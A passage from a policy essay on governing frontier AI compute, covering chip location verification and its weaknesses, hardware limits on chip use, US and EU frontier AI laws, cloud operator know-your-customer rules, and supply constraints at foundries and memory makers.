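Suppose the owner secretly resells the chip to a company in Shanghai. The signal now takes 24.24 milliseconds, and the limit grows to 4,848 kilometres, a circle that contains both Shanghai and Tokyo. A slow answer does not prove that anybody has moved the chip, because internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS gives the example of data that travelled 11,050 kilometres between Moscow and New York, which are about 7,500 kilometres apart. The owner can also easily delay an answer, or speed it up by leasing a private fibre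 line that avoids detours and congestion, but no signal in fibre can travel faster than the formula allows. A fast enough answer therefore shows that the chip is within the permitted distance. IAPS suggests setting a hard time limit and treating any chip that exceeds it as unverified, so that an investigator can ask why.

A smuggler might use radio or laser links, which are faster than fibre. To guard against this, the regulator could calculate distances using the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond. The test would then show only that a chip that really is in Tokyo is within about 1,400 kilometres of the server in Osaka. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so the test could no longer rule out Shanghai. IAPS expects such failures to be common under the stricter limit, perhaps occurring in more than half of cases. More servers would help, and one in Tokyo would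 solve the problem in this example. IAPS estimates that a few dozen would be enough for the whole world, with most of the effort going into places close to restricted countries.

Location checks would cost little for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the firmware (the chip's built-in software) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, and Avellar and Grunewald say the method could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier assessment, also rated it highly feasible but estimated it would take two to four years. Nvidia is working on its own version, which would estimate a chip's location from the time signals take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers and would start with the Blackwell generation,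 according to a Reuters report summarised by TechInformed. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location check on exported chips.

Even a perfect system would not detect a smuggler diverting a chip before anyone had switched it on, because a chip cannot respond while it is in a crate or a warehouse. The response also contains no information about what the chip is computing or for whom.

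The more technical weakness is the secret key, because someone who extracted it could leave a decoy in Tokyo to answer the server and move the real chip to Shanghai. Nvidia did not design its security to withstand a skilled attacker with the chip in a laboratory. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Its program makes the chip's processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed serves as a fingerprint. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, or 100% when it could use the better of two attempts.

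Twenty-four chips are too few to show that the method would work for millions. Tee and Happel also warn that an attacker might find a way to run the program faster. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% speedup would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel an extra 2,900 kilometres in each direction. The fingerprint would then still identify the chip but could reveal almost nothing about its location.

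Critics also worry about surveillance, though location checks are a fairly mild case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that the measurement typically identifies only the country, and that a suitably designed chip could delay its answers to reveal even less. But the measurement can be precise if the server is very close to the chip, so privacy depends partly on who decides where the servers go.

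### Checking and limiting what a chip does

Attestation lets a chip prove what state it is in. The chip measures its own firmware and settings, signs the result with its built-in key and sends it to a server, which compares it with the expected values. Nvidia now offers this free through Fleet Intelligence, which can check every chip daily. Customers choose whether to install it. The attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

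A successful check shows that nobody has tampered with the firmware, but not whether the chip is training a dangerous model or recommending videos. Secure areas inside the processor might eventually let a developer prove facts about a training run, such as how much compute it used, without revealing the model. But frontier training runs use thousands of chips at once, and Ansari considers today's technology better suited to tasks on a single chip.

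Limits on use are the most powerful measure but the least developed. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have described two designs. In "offline licensing", a chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. In a "fixed set", chips could exchange data at full speed only within a group approved in advance. Ansari considers off-switches plausible but in need of research, and limits on the connections between chips "speculative". Slow connections may not prevent training for long, because start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, using chips on different continents.

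The extra circuits would take up little space. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Making the blocks resist attack is harder. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could develop adequate security in 18 months to four years. More than two years later, Ansari wrote that the necessary mechanisms still lacked working prototypes, and cited an estimate that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Together, these estimates imply that a programme starting at the end of 2026 would be complete between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

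Nvidia has tried to limit the use of its chips once before. In February 2021 it launched a gaming card that halved its speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and it later extended the limiter to other cards. Within weeks Nvidia had accidentally released a test version of its software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 mining programs could restore full speed. The programmers who defeated the limiter had a financial motive but no access to Nvidia's designs. Hardware with better-protected keys would be harder to break, but a government or a large company would put far more money into breaking it. CNAS accepts that existing security is not good enough to enforce limits on chip use and proposes to improve it in stages. Chipmakers would first use firmware updates to add an early version of operating licences to chips bound for places where smuggling is likely. The next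 chips would show evidence of tampering, backed by occasional inspections, and later generations would resist tampering altogether.

Opponents also fear that a control meant for regulators would give attackers a way in. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location verification, replies that the method uses functions already in the chips and adds no new hardware weakness. That answer is reasonable for location checks, which only require a chip to reply, but not for operating licences, because anyone who stole the licensing keys could shut down data centres. CNAS rightly says that licences need no secret back door, but an openly declared off-switch would be just as dangerous if attackers gained control of it. Many countries would also object to giving a foreign government that power. Nvidia seems well aware of the concern. When it announced its monitoring software, it told CNBC that "There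 is no kill switch", in a statement carried by Vietnam Star.

None of these features helps much with chips already sold. Nvidia could send out new firmware, but owners may refuse to install it or go back to the old version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that the H100's protection against going back is probably too weak. New sales would quickly shrink the old chips' share of the world's compute. If the total keeps tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimates it has been doing, chips sold before a rule took effect would make up a third of it after one year and under 4% after three. But a cluster that can train a frontier model today could still train an equally capable one in 2029, and better algorithms might let it train something more dangerous.

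RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers separate devices that could monitor existing chips from outside, by inspecting the data that passes between the chips or measuring how much power they use. This approach avoids relying on the chips' own security and shifts most of the work from the chipmaker to the data centre operator.

### Competition policy and Nvidia's own interests

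Compute governance relies on having few suppliers, while competition authorities generally want more. Belfield and Hua (2023), in *Compute and Antitrust*, urge those authorities to pay more attention to chips, partly because compute is easy to measure and divide. They mention remedies such as splitting a cloud company in two and giving competitors access to chips or manufacturing equipment. They also describe Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, which licenses processor designs to many of Nvidia's rivals. The European Commission found Nvidia's promise to keep Arm neutral inadequate, and British and American authorities also opposed the deal. Nvidia abandoned it in 2022.

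Belfield and Hua do not discuss the conflict with safety regulation, and it is probably less serious than it looks. A register can cover ten chipmakers almost as easily as two, as long as all ten are in countries that apply the rule. The danger is a new supplier that the rule does not cover. Competition among covered chipmakers would even help, because lower prices give developers more to lose by refusing to buy. In the earlier example of a $9 billion batch of accelerators, if the price fell to $7 billion, the developer would accept a rule costing it up to $3 billion, instead of $1 billion.

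Competition law is a bigger problem for voluntary schemes than for compulsory ones. If chipmakers agreed among themselves not to supply unsafe developers, a court might well treat the agreement as a cartel, so a government would probably have to impose the condition or explicitly allow it. A compulsory scheme, however, may protect the largest firms from competition. Spending $12.5 million a year on location servers would be trivial for Nvidia but a real burden for a start-up with its first chip. A public network of servers that every chipmaker could use would remove most of that disadvantage.

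Nvidia designs its chips, writes their firmware and, when supply is short, decides which customers to serve first. Proposals for compute governance often treat the company as a passive supplier whose chips a government can release or withhold, which some commentators consider a serious mistake. Some of them imagine Nvidia using its position to join the race for advanced AI itself. This is speculative, and Nvidia would risk a great deal by competing with the few large customers it depends on.

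Nvidia's past behaviour supports a more modest version of the same view. The company was willing to restrict how customers used its products when it expected to profit. The GeForce clause steered cloud companies towards more expensive cards, and Nvidia launched the mining limiter alongside a separate line of cards for miners. A safety rule would more often reduce its sales. Under Nvidia's current plan for location checks, its own servers would measure where its customers' chips are, so a regulator that relied on those measurements would be trusting Nvidia to report its own customers. Avellar and Grunewald would let independent auditors carry out many of the other checks, but the United States does not yet have a system for accrediting them.

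## The case for regulating model developers

Regulators cannot use location checks or attestation to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, because a chip does much the same arithmetic for both. The company that trained a model can test it to find out whether it is dangerous. That company also holds the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), chooses the safeguards and decides when to release the model.

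Model developers make safety decisions that chipmakers do not. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025), a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, lists safeguards for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility. They include checking training data for planted vulnerabilities, monitoring use for illicit requests and giving models to the government for testing before release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back "when something looks wrong".

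A duty on the developer also applies no matter which chips it uses, so the developer cannot avoid the duty by switching suppliers or designing its own chips.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Lawmakers usually decide which models to regulate by how much compute went into training them. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the reasons: for a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability, it is fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold exempts small companies.

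Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers as companies, rather than individual models that pass a computing threshold. Their main example is o1-mini, a much smaller version of OpenAI's o1, which improved its answers by "thinking" for longer. OpenAI released both models around the time California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, in September 2024. o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, but it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

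Training compute is also becoming harder to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the compute one model uses to generate training data for another, and how to treat a run that crashes and restarts or a model that keeps learning after its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a regulator could settle these questions, but they expect states to settle them differently and companies to design models that stay just under the threshold. Using dangerous capabilities as the trigger would create a worse incentive, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

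Some risks come from how a developer runs its company rather than from any particular model. A developer might hire a saboteur, quietly abolish an internal safety committee or let a foreign government steal an important algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A drug manufacturer's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it ships, so it makes more sense to regulate drugs one product at a time.

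Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company might have to report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any AI system it was training, storing or running, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a "new model". Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, and describe a range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

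A developer could try to avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. But banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious. A more practical weakness is that the spending figures come from the company's own accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest a trigger based on compute spending alone, which a regulator could check against the sales records of chipmakers and cloud operators.

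### Ball's argument against compute governance at home

Ball agrees that compute is physical and easier for governments to see than software. But governments have mostly used compute governance to deny AI to foreign adversaries, and Ball thinks denying compute to the domestic economy would be senseless.

In principle, chips could inspect their own computations for signs of misuse. Ball notes that this would free developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from having to monitor use, which they cannot do. But it would require a security weakness in every frontier chip and might let the government watch all AI computing. Ball points out that Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks partly through an access route that wiretapping law required. Such chips could also push users towards an underground market. Ball supports some rules for data centres, though,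 such as faster permits in exchange for strict cybersecurity.

These objections are strong against chips that inspect what they compute, which are among the least developed proposals for regulating chipmakers, but much weaker against a register or a condition of sale. Belfield, for example, would withhold chips only from developers that refuse oversight, and that plan needs rules for developers to follow.

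### What the current laws cover

California's SB 53, a milder successor to the vetoed bill, was the first American law on frontier AI safety. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers.

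Under SB 53, a company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model is a frontier developer. If its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has more duties.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. The final version covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and adopts California's $500 million revenue test. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a frontier law.

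The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models that used less compute.

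| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Over 10^25 operations (presumption) | No test | Under the 2024 text, duties from August 2025 and fines from August 2026 |

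An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that rate in training, 20,000 of them need about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations, and 200,000 need about two weeks. The American threshold is therefore low for a company with a modern cluster, and the revenue test is mainly what separates large developers from small ones. But a company that spends billions on training before it sells anything has lighter duties under the revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover that company fully.

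The American penalties are small. New York's amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. California's limit is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). These laws probably influence developers more through publicity and the risk of lawsuits than through fines.

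### The federal bills

In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years. A Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

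By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals, and none of them would override stronger state laws. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only bipartisan proposal, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government safety standards. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

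The SAFE AI Act would also let the government's AI testing centre require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities, or of the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most measurable of those inputs, so a law that regulates developers could limit compute without placing any duty on chipmakers.

The executive branch is already regulating developers without waiting for Congress. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models using criteria it has not specified. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A government can deal with developers individually only because there are so few of them.

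### How stable the frontier is

Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier in 2025. The five largest by compute are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and only xAI was founded after the start of 2023. In China, DeepSeek, also founded in 2023, soon reproduced the approach behind OpenAI's o1. By this rough count, two new companies have reached or nearly reached the frontier in almost four years, though including every Chinese company with a strong model would raise the number. The list of leading developers, which is about as short as the list of large chipmakers, has changed far more slowly than their models. This slow change supports the case for regulating companies.

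However, there are few frontier developers mainly because frontier training needs so much compute. If training became cheap, perhaps through better algorithms, a regulator of developers would have many new companies to oversee, and a regulator of chips would lose control over them. Regulating developers therefore still depends on compute being scarce.

The leaders' advantage is also short-lived. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so open-weight models probably trail the American frontier by a similar margin. A rule on American developers can govern how a dangerous capability first appears, but a company outside its reach may have the same capability within about a year. The rule is still useful if the government spends that year preparing.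 The short lead also limits how long a purely American rule can delay American developers before Chinese developers catch up.

### Restraint under competition

Regulating developers would matter less if they restrained themselves. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

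Amodei calls a six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" in such a close race. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), who published the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. By the group's estimate, delaying dangerous capabilities by one day requires Anthropic to postpone pretraining by two to three weeks, because its other research continues in the meantime.

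Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. If it did so throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland estimates that full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. All these figures come from one model with very uncertain inputs, so their agreement is weak evidence. But they suggest that a waiting period slows progress more than a late start to one training run.

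Competition explains much of the caution about going further. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. After reading Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing, Mowshowitz concluded that the company would accept outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow frontier development on its own. The November announcement went somewhat further. ARI adds that, within two years, all three leading developers weakened or sidestepped their own safety commitments.

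Amodei replies that competition can also raise standards. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that are easy to adopt. But a developer that slows down loses its competitive position, and attracting recruits is unlikely to make up for that.

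In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. Amodei's proposals, which do not rely on voluntary action, include compulsory testing, outside evaluators and limits on using AI to improve AI. A law that slowed every American developer equally would let each wait without falling behind the others, much as minimum standards on both firms made promises credible in Laufer and colleagues' model. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

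### Self-reporting, relocation and released weights

A regulator of model developers gets most of its information from the developers themselves. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that frontier AI differs fundamentally from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses because verification is difficult. Ball warns that a regulator who knows less than the industry tends to defer to it, and proposes that competing private bodies, licensed by the government, certify developers instead. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

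Supporters of stronger rules would have outside auditors and evaluators examine models before release, with roughly the same access as employees. Whistleblowers could report what the company left out. Ball and Ramakrishnan nevertheless expect the public to depend on developers for much of its information for the foreseeable future. Compute records could help regulators check that information. For example, if a cloud operator's records showed a huge training run missing from the developer's reports, the regulator would know to ask about it.

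Developers might also move, but leaving New York would not be enough to escape the RAISE Act, which covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A developer would also have to give up its customers there. The EU AI Act similarly applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. Such laws are less effective when a company keeps a model for itself, for example to trade on financial markets or automate its research. The company could train and use the model abroad without selling anything in the regulated market, though it would still need chips, which the United States may refuse to export.

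Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Ball notes that users can often remove the safeguards with very little compute, and that the developer usually cannot monitor how they use the model. Governments can regulate an open-weight model effectively only before its release, while the developer still has sole control and can test the model with the safeguards removed. Chip rules have little effect afterwards, because a finished model may run on a few dozen chips.

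Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks, but thought this could change. American law cannot require a Chinese developer to test its model before publishing the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many such developers. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with help from frontier models, whose developers would still need regulating.

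## The case for regulating cloud operators, or foundries and memory makers, instead

A regulator of model developers has to rely largely on what those developers report, and a chipmaker usually cannot stop customers from using chips they have already bought. Cloud operators have the chips in their own buildings while developers use them, so some researchers want operators to monitor developers and, if necessary, cut off their access. Another option is to regulate foundries and memory makers, because nearly every accelerator needs them, whoever designs it.

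### Four roles for cloud operators

Laws against money laundering require banks to identify their customers, keep records and act against illicit payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar duties for cloud operators, to support rules on developers rather than replace them. One operator typically serves several developers, so a regulator could reach many developers through a few companies.

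The paper gives operators four roles. As securers, they would protect their customers' models from theft. As record keepers, they would record who used how much compute, so that investigators could consult the records after an accident. As verifiers, they would check whether a customer's activity matched what it had reported. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off the compute of a customer that broke the rules.

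Suppose a developer says it is training several small models, each below the size at which it must notify the government. The cloud operator checks how many chips are working together and for how long. If this looks more like one large training run, the operator asks the developer to explain, and tells the regulator if the answer is unconvincing. The law could also forbid operators from providing enough compute for a very large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

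Operators could do some of this immediately, because they already keep detailed usage records for billing and routinely close customers' accounts. Heim and colleagues judge operators' security adequate against opportunistic thieves if the customer also takes precautions, but inadequate against persistent, well-funded experts, who are likely to target a frontier model.

### What an operator can see

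Without looking at a customer's code or data, a cloud operator knows who is paying, which chips the customer is using and how heavily. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from a finished model answering users' questions, and to estimate how many operations the run has used. A regulator could compare that estimate with a legal threshold such as California's 10^26 operations.

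Training a model has become harder to distinguish from using it since 2024. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems many times and reinforcing the successful attempts. Generating those attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering customers, so a cloud operator could easily mistake part of a training run for ordinary use.

An operator also cannot tell what data a developer is training on, or whether the developer has run a required safety test, without inspecting the code and data. For the same reason, it cannot shut down one dangerous model while leaving the customer's others running, though it can reduce the customer's compute or close the account.

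A developer might split its work between operators so that each sees only part of it. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that all operators report in a standard form, so that someone can add up the parts.

### Know-your-customer rules and remote access

The American government proposed rules of this kind in January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), American cloud operators and their foreign resellers would have had to identify customers, monitor them and report some of their activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that operators would have had to report any deal with a foreign customer if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that it could produce a large model useful for malicious hacking.

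The proposal implemented an executive order on cyberattacks, which President Trump issued in the last days of his first term, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The Commerce Department has not finalised the proposal, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists it as not enacted.

Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have done little to make American developers safer, because it required reports only on foreign customers. Microsoft would have had to report a dangerous training run by a French company, but not one by OpenAI. Heim and colleagues recommend also covering domestic customers who use frontier-scale compute.

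The newer rules are about China. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that export law did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

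The Biden administration tried to close this gap in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule controlled exports of some AI models and presumed that certain cloud services for Chinese customers would lead to such an export, as National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau of Industry and Security license remote access to export-controlled chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The 2018 export control law does not explicitly mention remote access, as the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) notes. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*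 supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a rule that regulates the chips in a data centre instead of their rental. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such a customer later. Data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt from the licence requirement.

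Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 16-bit operations. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

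The rule requires operators to trace who owns their customers and to track those customers' compute, which are two of a record keeper's main tasks. It is unclear how well operators will do this. Garcia Garcia (2026), in *Noticias de #semiconductores de la semana 47/2026*, notes that the rule does not specify how much information exporters must collect from a foreign data centre. A customer could probably also stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected operators, since the rule adds up compute only across data centres that are linked to work as one.

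### Operators that own, finance or compete with developers

An operator is most useful as a check when it has no other ties to the developer, which is rare among frontier developers. Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these companies, so that none could avoid the duties by classifying a training run as internal use, but each would be checking itself. Among the five largest American developers, operators' records would provide independent evidence only about OpenAI and Anthropic. For the other three, a regulator would have to send inspectors or compare the company's reports with chip sales and electricity use.

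Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from companies with a financial interest in their success. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an operator earns a profit of $1 billion a year from renting chips to a developer and also owns 15% of it. Cutting off the developer for a month would cost the operator about $80 million in profit. If the cutoff also reduced the developer's value from $400 billion to $380 billion, the operator would lose another $3 billion on its shares. An operator would not accept such a loss to avoid California's maximum fine of $1 million.

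Some operators have the opposite incentive. SpaceX rents an entire data centre to Anthropic while its own xAI division competes with Anthropic, and Google competes with Anthropic too. If operators could cut off customers on suspicion alone, these companies would have a commercial reason to use that power against Anthropic. It would be safer to let operators report suspicious activity and have the regulator decide whether to cut off the customer.

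Smaller cloud operators are becoming more important. At a semiconductor conference in October 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that they account for nearly half of the demand for new construction, according to 李 in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*. Many of them cannot borrow without a long-term order from a large cloud operator or developer. An operator that borrowed to build a cluster for Anthropic could go bankrupt if it cut Anthropic off, so it would be a poor enforcer, although it could still keep records.

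A developer could also move its work to a country with weaker rules, which is why Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential. Moving is difficult at present because compute is scarce and few operators anywhere have a frontier-sized cluster to spare.

### What every accelerator needs

If every developer designed its own chip, Nvidia would matter much less to a regulator. But the processors would still come from TSMC, and the memory from the same three suppliers. A rule applied to these manufacturers would cover Nvidia's accelerators, Google's TPUs and OpenAI's new chip.

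Memory is one of the scarcest inputs in the AI supply chain. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SK hynix has sold its output through 2029 and Samsung through 2027, and puts the three memory makers' gross margins at 75% or more. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, who spoke at the same conference as Patel, put the industry's margin at 88% to 90%. Nvidia's was 75% in the quarter that ended in October. Garcia Garcia reports forecasts that contract prices for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, will rise by 40% in 2027 and that buyers will receive at most 70% of what they order.

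Memory makers cannot expand quickly. According to Rasgon, high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many silicon wafers as the same amount of ordinary memory. New clean rooms, the dust-free halls where machines make chips, will start to open in 2027, but most of the new capacity will arrive in 2028 and 2029. Patel also sees a critical shortage of substrates, the small boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the server, partly because Japanese suppliers have been cautious about expanding.

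However, a shortage is not necessarily a chokepoint. Several companies make substrates, and high prices are already funding new factories. Rasgon says investors fear that memory prices will fall after 2028, when the new capacity opens. Lower prices would weaken the memory makers' bargaining power, but they would make regulation harder only if new companies also entered the market.

Parekh reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT increased its share of the world's DRAM from 4% to about 10% by the second quarter of 2026 and is now the fourth-largest maker of high-bandwidth memory. An American safety rule would have little effect on a Chinese memory maker that sold to Chinese chipmakers.

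Lithography is more concentrated than memory, but foundries can keep using the machines they already have for many years. A regulator could therefore use ASML to limit how much compute the world has in the 2030s, but not to punish a developer for something it did this year.

### Nvidia's advance purchases

Nvidia is trying to secure these supplies for itself. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* reports that by November 2026 Nvidia's commitments had grown by almost $250 billion in a single quarter, mainly for memory. They totaled about $530 billion, more than four and a half quarters of revenue at its latest rate of $115.8 billion a quarter.

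The commitments extend well beyond memory. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that in October Nvidia made deals worth billions of dollars with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, for delivery from 2027 through 2028. Nvidia announced further agreements in November (NVIDIA, 2026). Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, plans to dedicate more than 3.5 times as much capacity to Nvidia as it does now, with production starting in the second half of 2027. Samsung Electro-Mechanics will supply more substrates, and Amkor and SPIL will add packaging capacity.

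These purchases make Nvidia harder to bypass, because a developer with its own chip design still needs memory and packaging that Nvidia may have already reserved. Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia effectively denies its rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other suppliers, though that may overstate the effect, given how fast shipments of Google's TPUs are growing. Nvidia also has to sell enough accelerators to use everything it has ordered, which makes it harder for the company to refuse a customer on a regulator's behalf.

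Nvidia is also looking for new suppliers. Parekh relays a report by *The Information* that TSMC has drawn up plans, at Nvidia's request, to make 3D DRAM, memory with vertically stacked cells. TSMC replied that it does not comment on rumours and that its mission is to be a trusted foundry for logic chips (processors). Volume production could take years. If TSMC succeeded, buyers would have another source of memory. A regulator that already dealt with TSMC would have no additional company to cover, but it would depend even more on TSMC's cooperation.

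### Whether a foundry could carry a safety rule

TSMC has reportedly begun to examine its customers more closely. According to Garcia Garcia, it will check whether they can pay for their orders by looking at their past defaults, cash reserves and position in the industry. It still fills orders in the order they arrive. These checks protect TSMC's investment and have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that a foundry with more orders than it can fill can ask its customers detailed questions.

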